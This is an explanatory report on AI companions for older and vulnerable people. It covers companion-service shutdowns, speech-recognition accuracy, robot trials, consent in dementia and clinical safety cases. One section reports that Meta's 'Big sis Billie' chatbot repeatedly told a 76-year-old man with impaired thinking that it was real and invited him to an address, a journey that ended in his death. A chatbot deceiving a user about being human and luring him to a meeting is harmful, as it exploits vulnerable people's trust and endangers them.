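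Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's bankruptcy auction with a bid of over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that the deal is a sale of data to a data buyer. It says the service will continue and adults will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. The buyer will not receive under-18s' accounts or data. The court still has to approve the sale, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

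For an adult user, this avoids a sudden loss but gives years of intimate messages to a company the user did not choose. Excluding minors protects their privacy, but a teenager attached to a character may lose it and every conversation they had. In the sale, the company chose between continuity and privacy on its users' behalf.

### What an orderly withdrawal would require

Advance notice is the easiest protection for a company to provide. Two weeks may be plenty for someone who uses a chatbot to tidy up emails, but a person who talks to it every night may need months to get used to the idea and find other support. When Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, it gave them about four weeks' notice and a daily limit that started at two hours and then shrank. A company that finds its model is dangerous cannot wait that long, but it could still explain what is changing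 and why, and keep the harmless parts of the companion.

Users should also be able to download their conversations and stored notes before the change. Jaime Banks found in a 2024 study that when the companion app Soulmate closed in September 2023, some users tried to recreate their companions on other services. Downloads would make this easier, which is a drawback if the new service has weaker safeguards. But they would also keep users from losing their only record of conversations about, for example, a parent's death.

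Some users will be in crisis on the day a system changes. When Replika changed in 2023, volunteer moderators on Reddit had to respond to its users. The company could have prepared by telling its support staff what to expect, giving users a number to call and making the change on a weekday morning, when more help is available.

If a new owner takes over, each user should decide whether their conversations go with the service. Transferring only the data of people who agree would protect privacy best, but anyone who missed the email asking for consent would lose their companion. An independent custodian could hold the remaining accounts for several months while users decide. A bankrupt company couldn't pay for this, so it would have to set the money aside while still solvent. Creditors also have a reason to oppose the arrangement if buyers will pay more for a service that includes its users'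 histories.

No one yet knows which of these measures would reduce distress, or by how much. A developer retiring a model could test the effect of longer notice fairly cheaply by randomly assigning users to receive two weeks', two months' or six months' notice, offering them all the same support, and asking afterwards how they coped.

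## What do older people want from a talking machine, and what do they get?

The Pew survey described earlier suggests that older people rarely seek out an AI companion. Instead, relatives, care services and governments bring companion systems to them, often as a small robot for the living room, so older people may not have chosen the robot they live with.

### What older people say they want

Satake and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people*, asked people about a companion robot that ran on an LLM. Seventeen older people in London tried it in focus groups, and eight outpatients in Osaka with mild cognitive impairment (a decline in memory or thinking less severe than dementia) used it at home for a week.

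Participants thought the robot could support lonely older people, but their acceptance depended on how it worked and how much control they had. They talked about slow replies and whose turn it was to speak. They felt a social presence, but found the conversation limited in depth and not always suited to them. They also worried about privacy, who would have access to such robots, and robots replacing human contact.

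The study did not test whether anyone became less lonely. The researchers also sorted the Japanese interviews into themes drawn from the larger London group, so they may have underplayed problems that arise only when someone with a failing memory has the robot at home.

People's requests also depend on what they have just tried. Someone who has struggled with a slow robot will probably ask for a faster one. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* describes workshops with 28 older people in Sweden, who watched a researcher demonstrate the robot for two minutes but did not use it themselves. The researchers wanted to hear people's wishes before current technical faults could shape them. But people who haven't used the robot may ask for things they would dislike in practice.

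Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don't Pretend To Be Human* (2026) reports on 140 adults in Singapore, aged 60 to 89, who talked to Ami Chat, a chatbot with a cartoon avatar that speaks in short, colloquial phrases. People were more inclined to use it if its responses felt genuine and the conversation felt like one with a friend, but those who found it more human-like were less inclined to. Developers, by contrast, often assume that a companion should seem as human as possible.

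The headline overstates the evidence. The researchers did not compare a human-like version of the chatbot with a plainer one, and they asked people what they intended to do, not what they later did. Still, the result suggests that a chatbot can be good company without pretending to be a person.

### When the software mishears

Most voice systems turn speech into text before an LLM processes it, so a transcription mistake affects the whole reply. Researchers usually report the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person said. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which software turns "no I can" into "no I can't". That is one error in three words, or 33%, and it reverses the meaning.

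Tay and colleagues tested seven speech recognition systems, including GPT-4o Transcribe and Gemini 3 Pro. In *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?*, van Dijk, Kuiper and colleagues (2025) recorded ten older Dutch people talking to a chatbot about health and daily life. To protect their privacy, each played another person of a similar age. In *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026) used recordings of 83 older Americans reading commands to Amazon's Alexa. In *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, Alsayegh and Masood (2025) tested eight commercial services on dysarthria, slurred or weak speech caused by illness or injury that affects control of the speech muscles.

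| Speakers | Software | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| English speakers aged 50 and over | Seven systems | 0.2–2.9% |
| Older Chinese speakers | The same seven | 18.6–52.6% (of characters) |
| Older Dutch people, in conversation | Best of eight models | 6–12% |
| Older Americans with normal cognition | Whisper small and medium | about 12% |
| Older Americans with mild cognitive impairment | Whisper small and medium | about 14% |
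| Older Americans with dementia | Whisper small and medium | about 32% |
| People with mild dysarthria | The leading commercial services | about 1–2% |
| People with severe dysarthria | All eight commercial services | over 51% |

Age alone seems to cause few errors in English, at least when people read aloud, but many people over 50 do not yet have an old person's voice. The Chinese recordings were of conversations with very old people, so greater age and more natural speech may partly explain the large gap between the two languages. Error rates also varied with accent, from 2.2% to 6.8% for non-native English accents and from 7.5% to 62.5% for regional varieties of Mandarin.

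The seven systems had error rates of 38.7% to 73.9% when English speakers of any age said fewer than six words. A short clip contains little sound to work from, so the software may substitute a phrase that was common in its training data. When one of the Dutch participants said "it's okay", an older version of the speech recogniser Whisper wrote "thank you cordially for watching and until next time". Another version turned "again too complicated" into "yes it is very well", an error that could lead a chatbot asking about frailty to record a complaint as good news.

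The best Dutch result came from Whisper large-v3, but it may also slightly overstate that model's accuracy. The researchers produced the reference text by correcting Whisper large-v3's own transcripts, then scored every model against it.

The software recognised requests for reminders from people with dementia about as well as other people's. It did much worse with their commands, such as turning on a bedroom light, where errors could do the most harm to their independence. Two people had so much trouble saying the wake word, "Alexa", that the researchers left them out of the accuracy analysis. Everyone else read from a script, and Cohn and colleagues expect ordinary speech to be harder to recognise. However, the two models they used were small enough to run on a laptop, and the larger one narrowed the gap between people with dementia and the rest.

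The dysarthria figures come from only eight speakers, who had cerebral palsy or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling muscles. Stroke and Parkinson's disease also cause dysarthria and are common in old age, but none of the speakers had either.

### When the software interrupts

A voice system has to detect when someone has finished speaking. The simplest method is to wait for a fixed period of silence. The period has to be long enough that the system doesn't interrupt people who are searching for a word, but not so long that every reply feels slow.

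*When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026) measured the trade-off between interrupting people and making them wait, using Turkish speech. A system with a fixed timer had to wait 1.38 seconds after every turn to keep interruptions to no more than 10% of pauses. At that rate, someone who pauses 20 times while telling a story would still be interrupted about twice. A model that also used the words, which can show that a sentence like "I went to the" is unfinished, cut the wait by only about a tenth of a second.

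The recordings were not specifically of older people. Cohn and colleagues found that people with dementia spoke more slowly, and they recommend giving them longer to finish. A developer could let users set how long the system waits, which would also suit the London and Osaka participants, who wanted control.

Some systems stop talking when a listener murmurs "mm-hm" because they treat the murmur as an interruption. In *TurnBench* (2026), one of OpenAI's standard settings did this for 45.8% of such murmurs. Systems that waited about a second before deciding made the mistake only 5% to 11% of the time and still recognised most real interruptions. The faster setting could make a companion very hard to talk to for someone who murmurs out of politeness.

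### Hearing, set-up and unprompted talk

These error rates measure how well the software recognises the person's speech, not how well the person hears the reply. If a user mishears a question about medication, the software can record a wrong answer even when it recognises every word. Most people over 70 have some hearing loss, which usually affects high-pitched consonants first, so turning up the volume may not make a synthetic voice clear. The Swedish workshops slowed the robot's voice to 80% of its normal speed. The Dutch chatbot also displayed the conversation on a screen, which helps people who can read it.

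Studies often avoid set-up problems by setting up the device for participants. In a Japanese trial of a robot called BOCCO emo, staff installed it in each home, taught the person to use it and told them whom to contact if it failed. An older person whose family sends them a device by post may get none of this help.

Even after set-up, a voice device has no visible menu to remind its owner what it can do, so someone who forgets that it can phone their daughter will not ask it to. Cognitive impairment makes such forgetting more likely, but people with it can still use a device regularly. *A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot* describes five women aged 85 to 90 with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis. All five used the robot in daily life for 18 months, with occasional light help, and four wanted to keep it.

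A device that speaks first can remind people what it can do. An 84-year-old man in the BOCCO emo trial said its greetings at set times gave his life a good rhythm. But a greeting could annoy someone listening to the radio, and a question about pills could embarrass someone with a guest. So users need an easy way to silence the device, ideally without having to remember a command.

### Better conversation, modest companionship

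Developers have reduced some of these faults. In *Focus group-led refinement of an LLM-enabled companion robot for older people*, 17 people tried a GPT-4o tabletop robot before and after an upgrade. The typical delay before a reply fell from 9.8 to 4.7 seconds, and the share of spoken words missing from the transcript fell from 37% to 7%. The usability score rose from 56.2 to 66.9 out of 100. But the robot still interrupted people, and they still felt only a modest sense of companionship. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because the same people took part in both rounds.

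Blavette and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating a Large Language Model Into a Socially Assistive Robot*, tested a robot as tall as a person at a Paris geriatric hospital in 2023. The share of exchanges without an error rose from 27.8% with the old software to 70.2% with an LLM. The two versions had different users, and the team also improved other parts of the robot, so the LLM may not account for the whole increase. The figures cover only 28 of the 41 people recruited. The other 13 are missing for reasons that include refusing to engage with the robot and technical malfunctions, which a hospital would want to know about.

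A smooth conversation with a machine is only a first step, because an older person could have one every day and still be just as lonely.

### The Japanese trial

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) provides the clearest evidence about loneliness at home. Murayama and Takase randomly assigned 73 lonely people who lived alone in and around Tokyo to spend four weeks with or without a BOCCO emo robot. The 68 who finished had an average age of 82, and 64 of them were women.

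Loneliness scores, on a scale from 20 to 80, fell by 3.7 points with the robot and 0.6 without it. The 3.1-point difference was statistically significant, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 5.9. When planning the trial, the researchers had treated a 7-point difference as meaningful. Well-being also improved slightly more in the robot group, but depression did not, and people had no more contact with friends and relatives than before.

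The robot BOCCO emo sent each person's spoken message to a trained human operator, who wrote a sympathetic reply for it to read aloud, so it was not an AI companion in the usual sense. A 90-year-old woman said that talking to a robot can feel mechanical, but that talking to BOCCO emo was like talking to a person.

Murayama and Takase think their findings probably apply to automated robots too, because people describe similar experiences with both. That seems too generous, since people in the experiments described earlier felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. Having people write the messages may have been a large part of the benefit. The control group got nothing, and a weekly phone call from the operators might have worked as well. SECOM, which helped provide the service, funded the trial, and its staff handed out and collected the questionnaires. Murayama and Takase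 say the company had no role in the analysis.

### Other trials and pilots

*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* found both positive and null results for companion robots. In one two-month study, 30 older people with an AI care robot improved more on loneliness, isolation and depression than 30 without one. In a study of another robot, Hyodol, some groups of users became slightly less lonely and depressed, but the changes were not statistically significant. Nagata, Satake and colleagues (2025) found that people with cognitive impairment who lived alone accepted a conversational robot over 16 weeks, though they call the evidence of benefit preliminary. The five women who kept a robot for 18 months enjoyed talking to it but did not consistently improve on psychological scales.

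Simpler devices have produced similarly tentative results. Valerie Jones and colleagues (2021) gave Amazon Echo smart speakers to 16 people aged 75 or over who lived alone. After four weeks the participants reported less loneliness, but there was no control group, and taking part in a study may itself have made them feel less lonely.

RiverSpring Living, which runs homes for older people in New York, has piloted Meela, an AI companion that talks to residents by telephone. Residents need no new equipment or wake word, but telephones carry a narrower range of sound, which can make speech harder to recognise. When Tay and colleagues simulated a landline, the average recognition error rate rose from 4.1% to 10.4% for English read aloud but barely changed for conversation. Residents' mood reportedly improved during the Meela pilot, but it was small and had no control group, so the results don't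 separate Meela's effect from the effect of extra attention.

### Where New York's 95% came from

ElliQ, made by Intuition Robotics, looks like a desk lamp with a touch screen beside it. It can detect when someone is in the room and start a conversation, suggest exercise, keep track of medication or offer to call a relative. New York's Office for the Aging began offering it to older people in 2022. In August 2023 the agency announced that ElliQ had produced a "95% reduction in loneliness".

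The 95% figure appears to be the share of surveyed users who said ElliQ had made them feel less lonely. It does not mean that loneliness fell by 95%. A fall that large would be impossible on the scale used in the Japanese trial. Participants with the robot started at 41.2 on average, and the lowest possible score is 20, so their average score could have fallen by at most 51%.

The survey also covered people who were still using ElliQ. Suppose an agency gives robots to 100 people and 40 stop using them. If 40 of the remaining 60 answer a survey and 38 say the robot helped, the agency can report that 95% of respondents found it helpful, though only 38 of the original 100 people are known to have done so. Those who stopped may have disliked it, become ill or died, and the agency cannot learn which from a survey of continuing users.

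Such a survey is good evidence that many people who keep ElliQ like it and believe that it helps them, but it cannot show how lonely they would have been without the robot. Loneliness often eases some months after a bereavement, for example, so a widow who received a robot soon after the funeral might credit the robot for the change. New York could have tested the robot's effect by giving one to a randomly chosen half of a waiting list and measuring everyone's loneliness, including that of people who returned the robot.

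### Rules for a companion

*Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) examines the documents that guided ElliQ's design. The lead author works at the Hastings Center, a US bioethics institute, but Intuition Robotics' chief executive and product lead are co-authors. The paper analyses what the company intended and does not test what ElliQ does in people's homes.

The company's code of ethics addresses many of the objections raised in London and Osaka:

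- **Honesty:** ElliQ should never claim to be human, and should remind users who seem confused that it is a robot.
- **Human contact:** ElliQ should encourage contact with other people and limit how often it starts a conversation each day.
- **Selling:** the company should not use the relationship to sell further products.
- **Privacy:** ElliQ should share data only with the user's specific permission and avoid discussing medication in front of guests.

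ElliQ also cannot access a user's financial data, even if asked to. If a caregiver suggests a goal, such as walking more, the user has to agree before ElliQ promotes it.

An outsider could check some of these rules, for instance by counting how often ElliQ starts a conversation, but would find it much harder to establish whether ElliQ strengthens friendships. A suggestion to ring a friend also does little for someone whose friends have died. Berlinger and colleagues read the code as rejecting measures of success that put interaction with the robot ahead of interaction with people, yet New York announced more than 30 interactions with ElliQ a day as a sign of success.

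In 2026 Washington State began paying for ElliQ through Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Public funding makes a proper trial more important, because the same money could instead pay for visits or transport to a social club.

### The people who keep the robots going

Users don't see much of the work behind a companion robot. In the Japanese trial, each person exchanged an average of 5.5 messages a day with the robot, or about 187 a day for the 34 people who finished. If each reply took an operator three minutes, that would be more than nine hours of work a day. An LLM would remove most of this work, but someone would still have to visit when the robot stopped working.

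In care homes, this work tends to fall on staff. Blavette and colleagues cite earlier research in which health workers complained of complicated operation, short battery life, slow responses and rigid conversation. The anthropologist James Wright spent months in a Japanese care home that was testing several robots, and found that they created more work than they saved. Staff had to move, clean and start them, explain them to residents, watch while people used them and put them away. When the humanoid robot Pepper led exercises, a care worker had to stand beside it and copy its movements so that residents would join in.

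Paro is a robotic seal meant to calm people with dementia. Staff had to supervise it as well as the residents, because one resident grew so attached to it that she would not eat or go to bed without it, and another tried to remove its fur.

Wright did this research before LLMs. Better conversation might mean that staff no longer have to translate between robot and resident, but they would still have to charge the robot and settle arguments over whose turn it is. There is still little good evidence about how staff experience LLM-based companions. To find out whether one saves time, a care home would have to count all the time staff spend on it, including time spent comforting residents it has upset.

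### Consent and monitoring in dementia

Most of the better studies leave out people with dementia. Murayama and Takase excluded anyone with cognitive impairment, and Blavette and colleagues excluded people with severe impairment, delusions or hallucinations. The results may not apply to someone who forgets within a few hours that the voice belongs to a machine.

Consent is the first difficulty, because the ability to make a decision depends on the decision and on the day. A woman with dementia may be able to choose whether she wants a robot in the room but not understand what it means for a company to store her conversations. Or she may understand this in January but not in June. Intuition Robotics promises to make sure that users "truly" understand what they are consenting to. The company can keep that promise to her only by asking again, and it needs a plan for when she no longer understands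 the question. She can still object after that, for example by turning the robot to the wall, and her carers should treat that as a refusal.

Family monitoring creates a second conflict. Cohn and colleagues propose letting authorised caregivers listen to recordings and correct the transcripts, so that the software adapts to the person's speech. This could help voice-controlled lights respond to the person again, but it could also let a son hear his mother complain about him or say she is afraid of him. Cohn and colleagues say that users should control whether caregivers get access, but the people whose transcripts most need correcting may be the least able to exercise that control. One compromise would be to share only commands to household devices and keep conversation private, except when there are signs of immediate danger.

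### Is it wrong to be comforted by a machine?

In *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006), the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow argued that robots cannot provide the companionship older people need. Part of their argument concerns deception:

1. A robot does not care about anyone.
2. The comfort that it gives as a companion depends on the person believing, at some level, that it does.
3. People want to be loved and cared for, and merely believing that they are is not the same.
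4. So the robot does not provide the good that it seems to provide, and whoever supplies it for that purpose wrongs the person by deceiving them.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Suppose a daughter pays a stranger to write to her father in the name of an old friend who has stopped writing. The letters cheer him up and he never finds out. Many people would still think something has gone wrong in his life, because he values a friendship that no longer exists.

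One reply is that the second step is wrong. People cry at films without believing that the characters are real, and they can enjoy a robot in the same way. The Singapore results fit this reply, as does the earlier finding that very few chatbot users mistake the machine for a person. But to enjoy a fiction, people must keep in mind that it is one, and people with dementia can lose that ability.

Another reply is that comfort has value in itself. A frightened man with advanced dementia who calms down when he strokes a robotic seal is better off, whatever he thinks the seal is. Care workers already avoid correcting some false beliefs. If a woman asks when her dead husband will be home, a carer may ask her to talk about him instead of breaking the news again. But a carer can judge each time whether the truth would help, while a company decides in advance how its product will answer thousands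 of people.

A third reply compares the robot with what the person would otherwise have, which may be no company at all. The Sparrows answer that robots may add to this isolation, because managers and relatives who see that someone has company may feel free to visit less. In the Japanese trial, contact with other people did not fall, but four weeks is too short for a family to change its habits or a care home to cut its staff.

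The argument is strongest against systems that say false things about themselves, such as a chatbot that tells a confused person "I'm real." The chatbot could provide the same comfort without saying this. The argument is weaker against a robot seal that wriggles when someone strokes it, because wriggling isn't a claim.

### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

Thongbue Wongbandue was a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey whose thinking had been impaired since a stroke. In early 2025 he was exchanging romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot. It was a variant of an earlier AI persona that the company had created with Kendall Jenner.

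The chatbot repeatedly told him it was real, invited him to its apartment and gave him an address, according to Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025). IBTimes UK's *Who Is 'Big Sis Billie'?* says it also gave him an entry code and asked whether to expect a kiss when he arrived. His daughter pleaded with him to stay at home, but he set out in the dark with a suitcase to catch a train to New York. He fell near a car park at Rutgers University and injured his head and neck. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1180* (2025) dates the fall to 25 March 2025 and his death to 28 March.

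Meta declined to comment on the specific circumstances. A spokesperson said only that the chatbot was not Jenner and did not claim to be her. That does not address the claim that Bue was talking to a real woman, which was the one that mattered to him.

The fall was an accident and might have happened on another errand, but he made this journey because of the invitation. The messages carried a notice that AI had generated them, and it did not change his mind. Someone with impaired thinking may not read such a notice, may forget it, or may believe the affectionate messages that contradict it.

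His family had seen the danger but could not stop him. They followed his journey through a tracking tag in his jacket, but this did not prevent the fall. A rule forbidding the chatbot to claim to be human or invite a user to meet would have applied before he packed the suitcase. According to the news agency's longer investigation, Meta's internal standards for its chatbots contained no such rule.

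## How can a developer argue in advance that a system is safe?

Before releasing "Big sis Billie", Meta could have asked what might happen if the chatbot told a confused man that it was real. In some dangerous industries, engineers have to ask such questions before anyone uses the product. They set out their answers in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965.

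### From a fault to a harm

Safety engineers separate four things that people often run together. Take a service that telephones older people after they leave hospital:

- A fault is a defect, such as too few older voices in the data used to train the speech recogniser.
- A failure is the system not doing its job. The recogniser turns "I can't breathe" into "I can breathe".
- A hazard is a potential source of harm. The record now describes a breathless woman as recovering well.
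- The harm is what happens to her when nobody sends help.

A developer can add a control between any two of these. More recordings would remove the fault, and reading the answer back to the woman might stop the failure from becoming a hazard. The usual method works through the whole system in this way:

1. Define the use and the users. The service might call people over 70 for two weeks after discharge, in English, and give no advice on treatment.
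2. List the hazards, such as missing an emergency, sending a healthy person to hospital or opening the wrong patient's record.
3. Trace each hazard back to its possible causes, including the patient's hearing and the layout of the nurse's screen.
4. Estimate how severe the harm could be and how likely it is.
5. Add controls.
6. Judge the risk that remains. British engineers aim for "as low as reasonably practicable", which means weighing that risk against what it would take to reduce it further.
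7. Write the safety case, and revise it when the system or its use changes.

### ISO 14971 and the NHS standards

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, including software. Its third edition came out in 2019. It tells manufacturers how to manage risk but leaves them to set their own criteria for how much is acceptable. England also has two standards for health IT. Shahidipour (2026), in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*, compares all three:

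| | ISO 14971 | DCB0129 | DCB0160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Device manufacturer | Manufacturer of health IT | Organisation that deploys it, such as a hospital |
| Risks to whom | Patients, users and surroundings | Patients | Patients |
| Clinical input | A suitable clinician on the team | A named clinical safety officer | A named clinical safety officer |
| Who sees the result | The manufacturer can keep its file private, but must disclose remaining risks | The hospital has a right to the safety case report | The hospital writes its own |

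The split between manufacturer and hospital is useful because the manufacturer can test whether its software recognises chest pain, but only the hospital can check whether someone answers the nurse's phone on a Sunday.

Many of the systems described in earlier sections fall outside the NHS standards. The standards cover medical software that is part of a health IT system, but a self-contained medical app is exempt even if the NHS deploys it.

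The current versions of both NHS standards date from 2018. Shahidipour calls them mandatory, but NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes the present duty as one to "have regard to" them. Parliament has since created a stronger duty to comply, in force from July 2025, and extended it to IT suppliers in February 2026. NHS England expects to use these powers when it revises the standards.

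NHS England has been reviewing its digital clinical safety standards since December 2024, according to Digital Health's *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* (2024). NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* gives 11 September 2026 as the closing date for the consultation. NHS England accepts that the current standards do not adequately cover the risks of AI. All 11 of its focus groups wanted clinical risk management to remain compulsory and named AI governance among the gaps.

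Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, traces the difficulty to an assumption that the same input always produces the same output. An LLM can give different answers to the same question, and the standards don't say how a manufacturer should show that a model's behaviour has not drifted. Gigiu suggests adding evidence about why a model produced its answers, but his worked example is a simulated sepsis warning system, which is much easier to explain than a conversational one.

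### A method for conversational systems

Aftab (2025), in *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)*, a doctoral thesis at the University of York, adapts the general method to software that talks to patients. He starts with a catalogue of failures, so that analysts do not have to think of them all from scratch. It covers software, hardware, users and surroundings, and draws many of its examples from earlier research:

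| Source of the failure | Example | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | "OK urgent referral" becomes "OK her age is two" | A wrong age enters the record |
| Understanding | A question about benazepril, for blood pressure, gets the dose of Benadryl, an antihistamine | The patient takes the wrong drug |
| Decision-making | The system forgets that the patient takes lisinopril and suggests Sudafed | A harmful drug combination |
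| Design of the conversation | A therapy chatbot accepts free text about suicide but has no crisis procedure | It answers as if suicide were a topic to work on |
| Surroundings | Ward alarms drown out part of a sentence | A wrong drug name or dose |

Aftab traces many software failures back to the training data or the model. For instance, the data may include too few examples of a rare but urgent symptom, or the model may be confident when it is wrong.

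He tried the method on a system, given the pseudonym Hinata, that was already in use at several NHS trusts. It telephones patients after cataract surgery and asks about five symptoms: redness, severe pain, disturbed vision, new floaters and flashing lights. Software then decides whether the patient should return to hospital. Hinata has separate components for recognising speech, working out what the patient means, choosing the next step and replying, and is not an LLM.

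Aftab looked for hazards by mapping the information that passes between these components and the people involved, and asking at each point whether it could be missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong. This can reveal mundane problems that a team discussing "AI risk" might overlook. For example, a human supervisor could enter a decision before the summary of the call was ready, so he recommended locking the form until then. The exercise also led him to change his catalogue, which had not originally given supervisors their own category.

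The analysis identified four hazards: failing to refer a patient who needs it, referring one who doesn't, referring too late and calling the wrong person. Developers and clinicians rated the severity of a missed referral as "major", because an untreated retinal detachment can cause blindness, and its likelihood as "low". Together, these ratings made the risk "undesirable", so it needed further controls where practicable. The risk of an unnecessary referral was acceptable.

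There is some reason to doubt the low likelihood rating. Aftab intended the ratings to describe risk before controls, but the group considered Hinata's confirmation questions and human review when rating this hazard. The safety case then relies on much the same controls to argue that the hazard is adequately managed. Anyone reusing the method should rate the risk once without the controls and once with them, so that readers can see how much difference the controls make.

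### Requirements and the argument

Aftab turned the hazards into requirements at three levels. For missed referrals they include:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Whole system | Let patients confirm or correct what the software understood, and use a fallback when its confidence is low |
| Model | Recognise at least 90% of mentions of critical symptoms, and at least 90% of remarks outside its scope |
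| Data | Include at least 20 different training phrases for each symptom, and retrain at least quarterly or when accuracy falls by more than 3% |

A model that only just met the 90% target would miss one in ten mentions of a critical symptom. The argument for safety therefore depends heavily on what happens next in the call.

Aftab sets out that argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram developed at York. Boxes hold the claims, and lines connect each one to the narrower claims or evidence that support it. Part of Hinata's looks like this:

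- Claim: Hinata is acceptably safe for follow-up calls after cataract surgery.
  - Claim: missed referrals are under sufficient control.
    - Claim: errors in understanding patients do not contribute too much to missed referrals.
      - Claim: the model recognises at least 90% of critical symptoms. Evidence: test results.
      - Claim: the training data are good enough. Evidence: data logs and training reports.

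Other boxes give the context, such as the type of surgery, because nobody can show that a system is safe for every use. Separate arguments give reasons to trust the evidence.

The notation also uses a hollow diamond to mark a claim that the developer has not yet supported. Aftab used it for a prototype that calculates insulin doses for women with diabetes in pregnancy. If a woman weighing 70 kilograms gives her weight as 154 pounds and the software takes that as kilograms, a dose based on weight will be more than twice what it should be. Aftab therefore required the system to name the unit and repeat the number back to her. But it might still misread her weight as another plausible number with high confidence, and the prototype had no reliable way to detect this. The diamond makes that gap easy to see, whereas a long written report could obscure it.

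There is little evidence that the method works. Aftab interviewed one technical and two clinical stakeholders about the Hinata analysis, and they found the hazards realistic and the structure useful. No patients took part, and the interviews cannot show whether the analysis led Hinata to miss fewer complications. Aftab also says he has not established whether the method applies to LLMs.

### Estimating harm by simulation

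"Low" and "major" are rough labels. *Leveraging simulation to provide a practical framework for assessing the novel scope* (2025) proposes putting numbers on the path from an LLM's error to a patient's injury. It uses two probabilities from medical device practice:

- P1 is the probability that a hazard leads to a hazardous situation, in which someone is exposed to the danger.
- P2 is the probability that this situation causes harm.

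Multiplying these probabilities gives the overall chance that the hazard ends in harm. The example is a chatbot talking to a user who may be suicidal. The team generated test messages with Gemini 2.5 Pro, had psychiatrists check them, and measured how often 14 open models failed to detect suicidal thoughts, requests for therapy and conversations that had turned into therapy. The models ranged from 270 million to 70 billion parameters, and the larger ones generally did better, with notable exceptions.

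The team used these miss rates to estimate P1 at between 0.00000002 and 0.00026, and P2 at between 0.00007 and 0.0096. Multiplying the two lowest estimates gives about one harm in 700 billion, while multiplying the two highest gives one in 400,000. It may not be valid to pair the estimates this way, but a regulator would respond very differently to the two results.

A simulation can measure how often a model misses test messages, but not what a suicidal person does after a real message is missed, so P2 has to rest on assumptions about that person's life. The test messages are also flawed, because Gemini made frequent errors when writing the suicidal and therapy-like ones. In the Oxford trial described earlier, simulated patients did not predict well what real people did. Such a calculation may be most useful for finding which assumption changes the answer most, so that developers can collect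 real evidence on it.

### Ten thousand telephone calls

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hospital telephone service calls 10,000 people a month and that 0.5% of the calls involve an emergency, such as a patient with signs of a clot in the lung.

- Emergencies: 10,000 × 0.005 = 50
- Missed by the software, which detects 95%: 50 × 0.05 = 2.5
- Still missed after a nurse's review, which catches 60% of those: 2.5 × 0.4 = 1

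One emergency a month, or about 12 a year, gets past both. Modest changes in the assumptions make a large difference:

| | Software detects | Software misses | Nurse catches | Still missed each month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 95% | 2.5 | 60% | 1 |
| Patients understate their symptoms | 80% | 10 | 60% | 4 |
| Nurse trusts the software too much | 95% | 2.5 | 20% | 2 |
| Both | 80% | 10 | 20% | 8 |

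Older patients may well understate symptoms. A woman who can hardly cross the room may say she is "a bit puffed" because she doesn't want to bother anyone. The second row probably overstates the share of missed emergencies that the nurse would catch, since a nurse who reads the transcript sees the same mild words that led the software to miss the emergency. If the nurse caught only 30% of the misses, seven emergencies a month would get through. The developer therefore has to measure the nurse's success on emergencies that the software missed, because a figure from ordinary emergencies, most of them obvious, would be too high.

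A nurse could also easily come to trust the system too much, because almost none of the transcripts contain a missed emergency. To find 2.5 missed emergencies a month, the nurse has to read nearly 10,000 transcripts, or about 4,000 for each one, which takes some 330 hours at two minutes per transcript. Aftab lists time pressure, fatigue and over-trust among the causes of reviewers' errors, but he did not measure them. In the physician study described earlier, doctors often gave up a correct answer when an LLM contradicted them. A nurse who sees a summary marked "no concerns" before reading the transcript is in a similar position.

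The service could hide the software's assessment until the nurse has recorded a judgement. It could also mix invented emergencies into the queue and count how many the nurse finds, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Having the nurse read only a sample would save time but weaken the safeguard. Hinata's reviewers check calls when the software is uncertain and as part of routine sampling, so they may see a confident mistake only if it happens to be in the sample.

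For patients who understate their symptoms, better questions might help more than a second reader. Symptoms are harder to play down in answer to "Can you walk to the kitchen without stopping?" than to "How is your breathing?" If such questions raised detection from 80% to 90%, the software would miss five emergencies instead of ten, and the nurse would have fewer to find.

Even the original 95% is uncertain. If it came from a test in which the software detected 95 of 100 emergencies, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. If the nurse still catches 60% of the emergencies the software misses, the two together would miss between one every two months or so and two every month.

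Whether one missed emergency a month is acceptable depends partly on what the service replaces. Nurses who called all 10,000 patients and recognised 98% of the emergencies would also miss one. But if they had time to call only 2,000 randomly chosen patients, they would miss about 40 emergencies, although some of those people would call for help themselves. An automated service that called everyone could then find far more emergencies, even if it was worse than a nurse at recognising them. The hospital would still have to add any cheap, effective control, because being better than the old arrangement does not make the remaining risk as low as reasonably practicable.

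### Dependence, deception and withdrawal

The same service could find every emergency and still hurt people. A widower may come to depend on the morning call and believe the voice belongs to a nurse who worries about him, then lose the calls when the programme ends, as planned, after two weeks. If 1% of the 10,000 patients became that attached, the service would cut off 100 of them every month.

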